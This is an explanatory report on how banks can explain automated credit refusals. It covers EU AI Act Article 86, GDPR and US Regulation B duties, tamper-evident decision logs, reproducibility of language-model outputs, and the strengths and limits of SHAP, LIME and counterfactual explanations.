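Article 86 applies only "to the extent that" EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 never applies when the GDPR right to an explanation does. The wording could also mean that the GDPR covers the logic of the score and Article 86 covers whatever remains, such as the officer's reasons. The text of the 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex keeps the rule that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from certain provisions unrelated to explanations. The bank therefore cannot use the Article 86 right to limit the GDPR right.

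For the applicant, the outcome depends heavily on office procedure:

| How the bank decides | GDPR right to the logic of the score | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses without an officer | Yes | Adds little |
| Officer sees the score first and departs from the policy in one case out of two hundred | Probably, because of SCHUFA | Probably covers the officer's part |
| Officer decides provisionally before seeing the score and often keeps to it | Probably not | Yes, if the final decision rests partly on the score |
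| Officer refuses because a payslip looks forged and gives the score no weight | Unclear if the bank normally follows the score | Doubtful, since the score was not a basis for the decision |

Article 86 matters most in the third row. AlgoSoc likewise expects the article to fill a considerable gap left by the GDPR, because it covers systems whose role in a decision ranges from advisory to decisive. In the last row, if the score made no difference, the bank could say that Article 86 does not apply. But to defend that position, it would have to tell the applicant that the score was not the reason, which is the most useful thing the applicant could learn.

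### Does the right already have effect?

Article 86 has applied since August 2026, well before the logging duties begin. But in 2026 the EU postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for the uses listed in Annex III, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates. Section 1 contains Article 6, which makes the systems on that list "high-risk". A bank could therefore argue that no credit model is legally a high-risk system yet, so Article 86 does not apply to any of them.

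An applicant can reasonably reply that Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the legislators did not include among the parts to postpone. Article 86 identifies the systems it covers by referring to Annex III, and a reader can find credit scoring in that list without consulting Article 6. European courts also tend to avoid readings that leave a provision without any effect.

The exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) is harder to overcome. Read literally, it keeps every credit model now in use outside the whole Act, including Article 86, unless the model's design later changes significantly. The right to an explanation would then have been in force since August, but no one could use it against a bank. The legislators may not have intended this, but it is a natural reading of the text.

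The text does not settle the question, and I would not advise an applicant to rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, noted on 13 August that the Commission's guidance on classifying high-risk systems was still a draft. In January, BEUC had asked for guidelines on Article 86 itself.

None of this affects the GDPR right, which also partly fills the gap in evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union recalled in SCHUFA that a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's principles. A bank that has to explain the procedure it applied will struggle to do so without knowing which data and which version of the model produced the score. Banks that follow their scores closely therefore have good reason to record both now. The gap is worst for applicants whose bank uses the score only as advice, because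 they probably lack the GDPR right and may have to wait for Article 86. AlgoSoc suggested in 2024 that people might find it easier to ask a national court for the logs and the technical documentation. Until the duties to produce those records apply, that route is less promising than it looked in 2024.

### The American duty to give reasons

US law requires lenders to explain a refusal of credit whether or not a machine was involved. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a consumer must generally notify them within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the consumer how to obtain them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

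The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders that combine scoring with human judgement to give reasons from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the lender gives the factors that lowered it. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an employee then refused, the lender gives the employee's reasons. If the score was neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and an employee then refused, the lender gives reasons from both. This rule is clearer than anything in Article 86. Under it, an American loan officer who refused an applicant because of a suspicious payslip could not send a notice that gave debts as the reason.

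However, American applicants learn less about each reason. A typical notice might state "excessive obligations in relation to income", and the lender does not have to explain how or why that factor counted against the applicant. The notice also does not show how much less debt would have been enough, which a European bank might have to disclose after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Such notices reveal so little about the model that trade secrecy is rarely an issue.

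In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by saying its algorithm is complex. The bureau can withdraw guidance, as it did with dozens of documents in May 2025, but the statute itself requires specific reasons, and only Congress can repeal that requirement.

### Two answers to the applicant

Suppose the officer at the applicant's bank refused because of the score, and the bank sends this reply:

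> We assessed your application with an advanced statistical model that considers many factors, including income and credit history. Your result did not meet our lending criteria. The model is confidential, but an experienced member of staff took the final decision.

It would probably fail under all three laws. The applicant cannot tell which data the bank used or what counted against them, and the bank has decided for itself what to keep confidential. The last sentence suggests that the officer decided independently, which is misleading because the bank's officers almost never depart from the policy. An American regulator would object that "lending criteria" is not a specific reason.

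A better reply is only slightly longer:

> Our scoring software estimated an 18 per cent chance that you would not repay this loan. We normally refuse above 15 per cent. The software used your monthly income of €3,100, your existing debts of €14,000 and two late payments last year. Your debts raised the estimate most. With debts of €9,000 and everything else unchanged, the estimate would have been 14 per cent. A loan officer saw the estimate, read your file and found no reason to depart from our policy. Officers depart from it in about one case in two hundred. If any of these figures is wrong, or you want to contest the decision, you can write to us and another officer will review it.

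This explanation would probably pass, because it gives the data, a counterfactual, the role of the score and the main elements of the decision in plain language, without disclosing a formula. BEUC might still want to know whether anyone had tested the model for bias. The statement about one case in two hundred goes beyond what Article 86 clearly requires, but without it the applicant might spend weeks trying to persuade an officer who rarely overrules the score.

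The reply is useful only if its facts are correct. If the model actually received an income of €1,300, or the officer refused because of the payslip, the bank's explanation to the applicant is false, even though it is clear and courteous.

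## How is a decision logged so that it can be reconstructed?

A bank that wants to check its letter to a refused applicant needs records from the day of the decision, since nobody will remember months later which figures the model received. The AI Act leaves the contents of those records largely to the provider. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, advises providers to list what could go wrong, ask the developers whether the existing logs would reveal each problem, and consider logging another event if they would not.

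In the loan case, the model could receive a wrong figure, the wrong version of the model could be running, or the officer could refuse the loan for a reason unrelated to the score. A log that covers these possibilities allows reconstruction, which means establishing from records what happened in a past decision.

### One entry, field by field

Suppose the bank also uses a large language model, a model that generates text, to summarise each applicant's payslips for the loan officer. The instructions given to this model are called its prompt. Suppose also that the software that imports application forms swapped two digits of the applicant's monthly income, so the scoring model received €1,300 instead of the €3,100 stated on the form. A full entry for the refusal could look like this.

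| Field | Entry | Question it answers | What the bank loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Application 48213 | Which records belong to this decision? | It has to match the score, the summary and the refusal by guesswork |
| Time | Score 14:32, refusal 14:41 | In what order did things happen? | It cannot show that the score existed before the officer decided |
| Input data | Income €1,300, debts €14,000, two late payments | What did the model receive? | A wrong figure leaves no trace |
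| Source of each input | Income: application form, through import software 2.4 | Where did a wrong figure come from? | It can correct this case but not the cause |
| Model version | Scoring model 3.2 | Which model produced the score? | It may test or explain the wrong model |
| Prompt version | Summary prompt 12 | What instructions did the language model have? | It cannot tell whether new instructions caused a bad summary |
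| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 300 tokens | How did the language model run? | It cannot tell whether a length limit cut the summary short |
| Output | 18 per cent, and the full text of the summary | What did the software return? | It may explain a score that the officer never saw |
| Rule applied | Credit policy 7: advise refusal above 15 per cent | What did the score mean on that day? | It cannot tell whether 18 per cent was too high |
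| Person responsible | Loan officer L-07 | Who can answer for the decision? | It has nobody to ask |
| Final decision | Refused | What happened to the applicant? | It has a record of the advice but not of the result |

The input fields are the easiest to get wrong. The bank has to log the income figure that the model receives. If the software copies the figure from the application form instead, the log will show €3,100 and a reviewer will not see the error.

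The rule needs its own version number because banks change their limits. If the limit was 20 per cent in September and 15 per cent in October, a score between those limits led to opposite advice in the two months. The logged times are only useful if the clocks are synchronised. If the clock in the loan software runs ten minutes slow, the log will show the officer refusing the loan at 14:31, a minute before the model returned the score.

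### Two published formats

In most banks, these fields would come from several programs. The scoring software logs the model and its output, another program applies the credit policy, and the officer records the refusal in the loan system. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, compared more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions. None covered all four of the model, the rules, the links between systems and the human part, so he designed one that did.

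His format has six groups of fields:

1. the inputs, with the source and version of each;
2. the model and rules that the system applied, and the output;
3. the other systems that contributed to the decision or will use it;
4. signs of quality, such as the model's confidence or missing data;
5. any human override, meaning a person's decision to depart from the system's output;
6. the time, a sequence number and protection against tampering.

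Only ten individual fields are compulsory, and they don't include the inputs or the model version. A valid entry at the lightest of the format's three levels could therefore show little more than that a system refused application 48213 at 14:41 without an override, which isn't enough to find the swapped digits. Solozobov recommends at least the middle level, which includes the inputs, for every decision by a high-risk system.

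The bank also has to choose how to classify the refusal. It can log the score, the policy and the refusal as one automated decision. In that case, if the officer agreed with the advice, the format does not require the officer's name, because the officer overrode nothing. The bank can instead log the refusal as a separate human decision linked to the score, and the format then requires both a name and a reason. The second option is better for the loan case, because the officer is free to depart from the policy and so makes a decision even when agreeing with it.

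The format is for decisions with a definite result, and Solozobov excludes systems that generate open-ended text. The format fits the score well, but the bank would need to add fields for the summary and its prompt.

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, has a narrower purpose. It is a general model of provenance, the origins of a piece of data. It distinguishes things, such as a form or a figure, from activities and agents. According to Dublin Core, an organisation for metadata standards, an activity happens over time and acts on things, while an agent bears responsibility for an activity or a thing. Fixed relations connect them. In the loan case, some of these would be:

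- the import "used" the application form;
- the figure of €1,300 "was generated by" the import;
- the scoring run "used" the figure of €1,300;
- the score of 18 per cent "was generated by" the scoring run;
- the refusal "was attributed to" officer L-07.

A reviewer can follow these links backwards from the refusal to the form and find the step at which €3,100 became €1,300. The bank can also follow them forwards from version 2.4 of the import software to list every other application that passed through it and look for more swapped digits. The bank could not do this if the log named only "application form" as the source.

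PROV-DM is a vocabulary, so it does not specify which facts the bank should record. Solozobov also points out that the standard has no record for human overrides, and he cites research that found no way in its companion vocabulary to express why someone acted. The bank could use PROV-DM's links for the inputs and a format like Solozobov's for the decision.

### How a hash chain reveals a later change

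After a complaint, an employee might want to change €1,300 to €3,100 in the log so that the bank's letter looks correct. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data. The same data always give the same hash, but changing one digit gives a hash that looks completely different. Nobody has published a way to find two records with the same hash under SHA-256, a common hashing method.

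In a chain, the program calculates each record's hash from its content together with the hash of the record before it:

hash of record *n* = SHA-256(content of record *n* + hash of record *n* − 1)

The first record has no predecessor, so it needs a fixed starting value. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use the word "GENESIS". Real SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters, but four invented ones are enough to show the principle:

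| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:32, application 48213, income €1,300, score 18 per cent | GENESIS | a41f |
| 2 | 14:41, application 48213, officer L-07 refuses | a41f | 7b22 |
| 3 | 14:46, application 48214, score 6 per cent | 7b22 | e93c |

At 15:00, the bank sends the latest hash, e93c, to its external auditor. The employee's attempt then goes as follows:

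1. The employee changes the income in record 1 to €3,100. An auditor who recalculates the hash of record 1 gets c07e, but the log contains a41f, so the change is visible.
2. The employee replaces a41f with c07e in record 1. Record 2 still has a41f as its previous hash, so the two records no longer match.
3. The employee corrects record 2 and recalculates its hash, which becomes 5d90, and then does the same with record 3, whose hash becomes 18fa. The log is now consistent, and a check of the log alone finds nothing wrong.
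4. The auditor compares 18fa with the e93c received at 15:00. They differ, so someone has rewritten the log.

The outside copy is essential because anyone who can edit the whole file can rebuild the whole chain in a moment. It is also the only protection against the simpler trick of deleting the latest records. If the employee deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculating the chain shows whether someone has altered or shortened the log, but without an outside copy it cannot reveal that the last records are missing.

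A hash sent to an outside party protects only the entries the bank wrote before sending it. If the bank sends one hash each night, an employee could rewrite the day's entries before then unnoticed. The hash also shows that the log has changed but not where, so the auditor needs an older copy of the log to learn that the income was once €1,300.

A hash chain cannot prove that a record was true or complete when the software wrote it. If the software had copied €3,100 from the form into the log at 14:32 while the model received €1,300, the record would have been false from the start, yet every hash would match. If the officer phoned the applicant's employer before refusing and nobody logged the call, the chain would not reveal the omission. The chain also preserves honest mistakes, so when the bank discovers the swapped digits, it should leave record 1 unchanged and add a new record that refers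 to it, as Solozobov proposes for any information that arrives after the decision.

A bank that wants a court to trust its logs has good reason to build a hash chain, although the AI Act does not require one.

### An audit trail that includes approvals

Some of the most important events to log happen long before an applicant fills in a form. Ojewale and colleagues designed a log that covers a language model from its selection through training and testing to daily use. Small programs attached to the usual engineering tools record events such as the start of a training run, a test result or a change of prompt. People add their own entries when they approve a model for use, waive a normal control or vouch for something such as a data licence. Each of these entries gives the person responsible, their reason and any conditions.

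All of this goes into one hash chain, which auditors can check, filter by model or date, and export. Companies that do not want to show each other their logs can exchange signed references instead. The software company could give the bank the hash of version 3.2 and a signed statement that this version was tested, without revealing the training data. An auditor with access to both logs could later confirm that they refer to the same model.

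To show that the design works, Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library and worked through two invented incidents. In one, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's own underwriters later find unsuitable. The log would record which model version and prompt were in use that day, who had approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency change. Without it, the bank would have to piece this together from emails and configuration files.

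Ojewale and colleagues present a demonstration more than a test. They describe the extra load on a system as modest but give no measurements, and no auditor tried the log on a real complaint. The part that records conversations stores only hashes of the customer's question and the chatbot's answer and, optionally, a short preview. The bank would know exactly which version of the chatbot gave the advice, but it would not know what the advice was unless it had kept the text elsewhere. Ojewale and colleagues accept that such a log establishes the order of events but not their causes.

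### Reconstruction and replay

The bank can establish from the log that the model received the wrong income. The applicant will want to know whether this mattered. To find out, the bank needs a replay, which means running the decision again, either unchanged or with one thing altered. Here it gives version 3.2 the same debts and late payments but an income of €3,100. If the score falls from 18 per cent to 11, the error pushed the application over the limit. If it falls only to 17, the advice under the policy would have been refusal anyway.

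A replay needs much more than a good log. Mahale specifies both levels of record for AI agents, and most of his requirements also apply to a single model:

| | For reconstruction | For replay |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The values, or hashes with the values stored elsewhere | The same, exactly as the model received them |
| Model | The version number | A working copy of that version |
| Random choices | Nothing | The starting number, or seed, behind each choice |
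| Software and hardware | Nothing | Versions of the software, the type of chip, and whether the server's load can affect results |
| Outside data, such as a credit register | What the system retrieved | The same, with the time of retrieval |
| Output | The output itself | The output, for comparison |

Mahale thinks most logging tools already record enough to reconstruct a decision. He adds that recording the source of the random choices takes no effort if engineers include it when they design a system, but they cannot add it afterwards.

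Many credit models score applicants without any randomness. A typical one multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so the same version should return 18 per cent for the same inputs every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The output of the language model that wrote the officer's summary is harder to reproduce.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token to which it assigns the highest probability, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

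Running a language model again on the same prompt often doesn't reproduce its answer, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a language model that anyone can download. The lab gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

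The cause starts with rounding. Suppose a computer rounds every number to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if it adds the two fours first and then adds 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but the order in which they add numbers can still affect the result.

A server processes requests from many users together in batches, which are larger when the server is busy. The chip splits long additions differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from a different text. The summary that officer L-07 read may therefore have depended on how many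 other people were using the server at 14:32.

Results differ only when the size of the batch changes. Engineers had often blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip's many cores finish their work. But Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result each time, which would not be expected if that order were the cause.

The fix is to make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which engineers call batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix is slower because the chip can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In the lab's speed test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

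The slowdown from making a language model's answers reproducible depends heavily on the software and on what is measured. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34 per cent for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant operations can cut the amount of text a server produces by up to 74 per cent. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a reproducible answer also slowed down the ten others in its batch, and total output fell by 56 per cent. These slowdowns help explain why vLLM, a program similar to SGLang, offers batch invariance only as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* warns that it may reduce performance.

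The most recent results show a much smaller slowdown. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast methods but fixes in advance which of them the server will use. This system took between 1.04 and 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the existing reproducible modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long. The paper also reports that altering only the load on an ordinary server changed the model's answers on 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems, or 2.5 per cent.

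A bank should not trust a setting just because it has "deterministic" in its name. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang by comparing the numbers from which a model chooses its next token. Most modes gave identical numbers throughout with Llama 3.1. With Gemma 3, every mode failed some comparisons of every kind, for example when the server processed a prompt in several pieces instead of all at once. These differences are often too small to change a word. Qin and colleagues built a system that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, and proved, under stated assumptions, that it would give the same numbers in other cases. Their system is still slower than the standard software.

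*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) asks which parts of a system need to be reproducible, and at what cost, to meet a given governance requirement. For the bank's summaries, probably no part does. Storing the text the officer read costs almost nothing and shows exactly what it contained. The bank would also have to switch on reproducibility before the decision. If it does so only after a complaint, it will get the same summary every time, but not necessarily the one the officer read.

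Reproducibility matters more when the bank wants to know what caused part of the summary, such as a remark about irregular pay. The bank can remove one payslip and see whether the remark disappears. But if the remark also disappears in 5 out of 100 runs with nothing removed, a single run without the payslip proves little. Mahale's rule is to repeat the unchanged run first, measure how much the results vary, and report no effect smaller than that variation.

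### Models that change or disappear

Thinking Machines Lab notes that even a reproducible system gives the same answer only on the same type of chip with the same software versions. A bank that replaces its servers before a complaint arrives may therefore get a different summary from the same model, prompt and settings.

Often the model itself is no longer available. If the bank uses a language model over the internet, the provider can withdraw an old version, after which no customer can run it. The provider can also change a model without telling anyone. Ojewale and colleagues warn that suppliers may continue to patch or retrain models after customers start using them. The bank's log might then show the same model name for October and November even though two different models wrote the summaries.

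Companies that host models often offer both a dated version name and a general name that always points to the newest version. The bank should use and log the dated name. It can also send the same twenty test cases to the model every morning and store the answers. If many answers suddenly change, that suggests the model has changed, although small differences may only be due to the server's load. If replaying decisions is important, the bank can choose a model that it can download, and keep its own copy along with the software that runs it.

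The bank needs a promise from the software company to keep version 3.2 of the scoring model in working order, because the AI Act's ten-year retention rule covers only documents about the system, not a working copy. Without a working copy, the bank can still reconstruct the refusal from its log, but it can't find out what the score would have been with the correct income.

### What logging costs

Storing complete records of loan decisions is rarely a serious problem. Solozobov estimates that a complete record in his format takes 5 to 20 kilobytes, though he has not measured this. At that size, a bank with 1,000 applications a day would need at most about 7 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Systems that make many thousands of decisions a second cannot store a complete record of each one, so they have to keep shorter records for most cases.

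Replay can require far more storage. Mahale wants the provider to keep the probabilities from which the model chose each token, so that an original run can be compared with an altered one as precisely as possible. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per probability, the data for a 300-token summary would take up 60 megabytes, and the same bank would store about 22 terabytes a year. He calls this his most expensive requirement and accepts that attribution is possible without it, though less precise.

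The log contains personal data, including the applicant's income, debts and payment history. Under the GDPR, the bank may keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Article 17 also gives people a right to have their data erased. The bank can refuse while the law requires it to keep the records or while it needs them for a legal claim, but it must eventually delete them. Deleting record 1 from a hash chain breaks the chain. Early deletion protects the applicant's privacy but may destroy the evidence they would need to contest the rejection of their application.

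Solozobov suggests several remedies, one of which is to keep the income in a separate database and put only its hash in the chain. The bank can then delete the income later without breaking the chain, and an auditor can still use the hash to check whether a given figure is the original one. However, an income is easy to recover from a plain hash, because there are only 20,000 whole-euro amounts up to €20,000 and a computer can hash all of them in well under a second to see which one matches. The bank therefore has to add a secret random number to each income before hashing it, and delete that number together with the income.

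Another remedy is to encrypt each applicant's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. The encrypted data stay in the log and the chain remains intact, but nobody can read the contents. This works only if no copy of the key survives in a backup and nobody has exported the readable data to a spreadsheet. Destroying the key also makes the decision impossible to reconstruct. An auditor could confirm that the record of application 48213 had not changed, but could not read it. Solozobov concludes that these measures reduce the conflict but do not remove it.

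**Secrets in prompts.** Prompts can contain confidential material, such as the bank's signs of a forged payslip, and developers sometimes leave passwords in them. Logging complete prompts copies these secrets to a place where more people can read them and where entries are deliberately hard to delete. It is safer to log only the prompt's version number and hash and keep the text in a restricted archive. Many companies also use software that blacks out passwords and account numbers before they reach the log, but it misses secrets in unusual formats and sometimes removes figures that a reviewer needs. If a password does get into the log, the bank should change it at once.

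The fields used to hold the bank accountable also record how its employees work. The log shows that officer L-07 spent nine minutes on application 48213, and a manager could use it to rank all officers by speed. Solozobov's format records how long a person takes to override a system, because a very short time may mean that they barely looked at the case. Officers who know this could leave each file open for ten minutes to appear thorough. If they have to write a reason only when they depart from the policy, they also have an incentive to agree with it. The bank can avoid this by requiring a reason for every decision, though officers may then repeat a stock phrase such as "in line with policy".

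Ojewale and colleagues insist that logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers or users, and that access to them should be justified, proportionate and open to audit. The bank could let managers see an officer's entries only for a complaint or an audit, and could log every time someone views them. Codes such as L-07 protect officers' identities less than they seem to, because in a branch with three loan officers everyone knows who was working on a given afternoon.

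## Can a model's output be traced to its inputs?

With a complete log and a working copy of version 3.2, the bank can repeat the calculation that turned the applicant's figures into 18 per cent. But the applicant wants to know why the result was so high. The bank's letter said that debts raised the estimate most. This is an attribution, which divides a score among the model's inputs, or features. The letter also said that the estimate would have been 14 per cent with debts of €9,000, which is a counterfactual. If the model is too complex to read, the bank needs post-hoc explanation methods, separate programs that probe the model after it has produced a score.

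### How SHAP divides a score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It treats the features as the team members and the model's score as the earnings.

Take a credit model far simpler than version 3.2, with two features. It gives risk points, and the bank refuses at 25.

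| Income | Credit history | Risk points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Long | 0 | Approve |
| Low | Long | 10 | Approve |
| Normal | Short | 0 | Approve |
| Low | Short | 30 | Refuse |

An applicant with a low income and a short credit history gets 30 points. SHAP divides these points between the two features by introducing them one at a time, in both possible orders. If low income comes first, it adds 10 points and the short history then adds 20. If the short history comes first, it adds nothing and low income then adds 30. Averaging the two orders gives 20 points for income and 10 for credit history.

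For any number of features *n*, the share of feature *i* is:

φ(*i*) = sum over all *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

*S* is any group of the other features, including the empty group, and |*S*| is its size. *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* have the applicant's own values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, which is one half for both groups in this example. With 20 features, each feature has over half a million such groups, so software often estimates the result from a sample.

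Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a score among features that has three properties. The shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, a missing feature gets a share of zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's share doesn't fall. These are reasonable requirements, but none of them concerns what an applicant should do next.

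A bank would mislead this applicant by reporting that "your income mattered twice as much as your credit history." The score would be 0 with a normal income and 10 with a long credit history, so correcting either feature alone would reverse the refusal. The statement is misleading partly because SHAP divided the score, while the applicant asked about the decision. Applying the same formula to the decision, with refusal as 1 and approval as 0, gives each feature exactly one half.

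The other difficulty is that 20 of the 30 points appear only when both features are present. The Shapley formula splits these points equally by convention. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes that a feature can be weak alone but decisive in combination, and proposes a different split. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead attributes scores to groups of features. The bank could do the same and tell the applicant that low income and a short history together added 30 points, and that it would have approved the loan if only one of them had been present.

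### Compared with whom?

A model can't usually run with the income field empty. SHAP therefore fills the field with incomes from a comparison population and averages the resulting scores. The choice of population can change the answer completely, even in the model with two features:

| Comparison applicants | Points for income | Points for credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income, long history | 20 | 10 |
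| Normal income, short history | 30 | 0 |
| Low income, long history | 0 | 20 |

Two lenders could use the same model on the same applicant, calculate correctly, and still reach different explanations. A lender whose other customers mostly have low incomes would find that credit history was the problem, while a lender to young professionals would find that it was income.

The choice of comparison group can even change whether a feature appears to raise or lower the estimate. Lundberg and Lee show that when a model is a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose version 3.2 is such a model and each €1,000 of debt adds 0.8 percentage points, which fits the figures in the bank's letter. The applicant owes €14,000. If approved applicants owe €6,000 on average, the applicant's debts raised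 the estimate by 6.4 points compared with that group. If refused applicants owe €18,000 on average, the debts lowered it by 3.2 points compared with that group. Paying off €5,000 would lower the estimate by 4 points in either case.

The letter's statement that debts raised the estimate most is therefore incomplete unless the bank names the group it used for comparison, such as the average approved applicant.

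### LIME and its neighbourhood

LIME, a slightly older method, approximates the model's behaviour on applications similar to one applicant's. It creates many altered copies of the application and runs them through the model. It then fits a weighted sum of the input features to the model's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

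The user has to decide which altered copies count as close to the original case, and Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for making this choice by rule of thumb. LIME also generates the altered copies at random, so a second run can give a different explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

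### How to find a counterfactual

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that organisations give people counterfactuals like the one in the bank's letter. These don't require explaining the model's internal workings.

A program finds a counterfactual by searching for an altered applicant *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

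λ × (score of *x′* − target score)² + distance between *x* and *x′*

Here *x* is the real applicant. The search works as follows:

1. The bank keeps the model fixed and chooses a target, such as 15 per cent.
2. The program starts from a random *x′* and adjusts its figures little by little to reduce the sum.
3. It increases λ, which makes missing the target more costly, until the score is close enough to the target.
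4. It repeats the search from other starting points and keeps the best result, or several different ones.

There are usually many answers, because an applicant might get below the limit with less debt, a higher income or a smaller change in both. The measure of distance determines which answer is nearest. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people, so that a €1,000 change in debt does not count a thousand times as much as one late payment. They then add up the changes, which favours answers that alter only a few features.

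One test of this method used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. The program searched for the smallest change to a student's inputs that would produce an average prediction. With a cruder measure of the size of a change, it suggested earlier grade averages of 8.4 and minus 1.6, which no student can have. With the recommended measure, it left earlier grades unchanged, but for the two black students in the example, reaching an average prediction required a higher exam score and being white.

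Nobody can act on that advice, but it is good evidence that the model's treatment of these students depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that the model ignored race. The same network scored the other three students, and their counterfactuals left race unchanged.

Advice that a person cannot follow is often hard to spot. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, a study of lending, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) found that lists of important features from SHAP or LIME can give people "reasons without recourse". They propose ranking each feature by the probability that changing it alone would get the applicant the desired result. The list would then leave out features that the applicant cannot change, or cannot change enough.

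Even when a person can make the recommended change, it takes time, and the model's other inputs may change in the meantime. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant aged 32 whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She gets a better-paid job, saves for two years and applies again. By then her age and income have also changed, and a complicated model might refuse her even though she followed the advice. She also assumes that saving $16,000 would be at least as good as saving $14,000, but such a model might treat the higher balance less favourably.

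The proposed remedy is an explanation card, which states how far the advice holds. One card, for a model trained on German loan data, advises an applicant to save 100 marks. The advice also holds for any larger amount, but only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, a condition few applicants would have guessed.

### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then ran six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One was German Credit, which describes 1,000 loan applicants using 20 features each.

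The methods often disagreed severely. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German Credit dataset, perhaps because it has more features. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

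Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. In the model with two features, SHAP gives income 20 points and credit history 10. A method that uses only the applicant's nearest neighbours would give 30 and 20, the drops in the score when each feature changes on its own. Both pairs are correct, so a practitioner has no way to decide which method is right.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a newer study of credit, confirmed the problem. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them rather differently. LIME's top feature, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. A difference like this could change which reasons a US notice refusing credit gives.

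Researchers have also measured how stable each method's explanations are, with mixed results. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME less stable than SHAP, and LIME's stability on German Credit ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the type of model. But *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found both methods highly unstable on a neural network for home-equity credit, and SHAP slightly less stable than LIME on another dataset. The two papers use different measures, so a bank would have to test its own model.

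*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. This gives practitioners fewer conflicts to resolve, but two methods can agree and both mislead. *XALIGN* (2026), again using German Credit, suggests more modestly that analysts can treat agreement as a sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to investigate before they act on a prediction.

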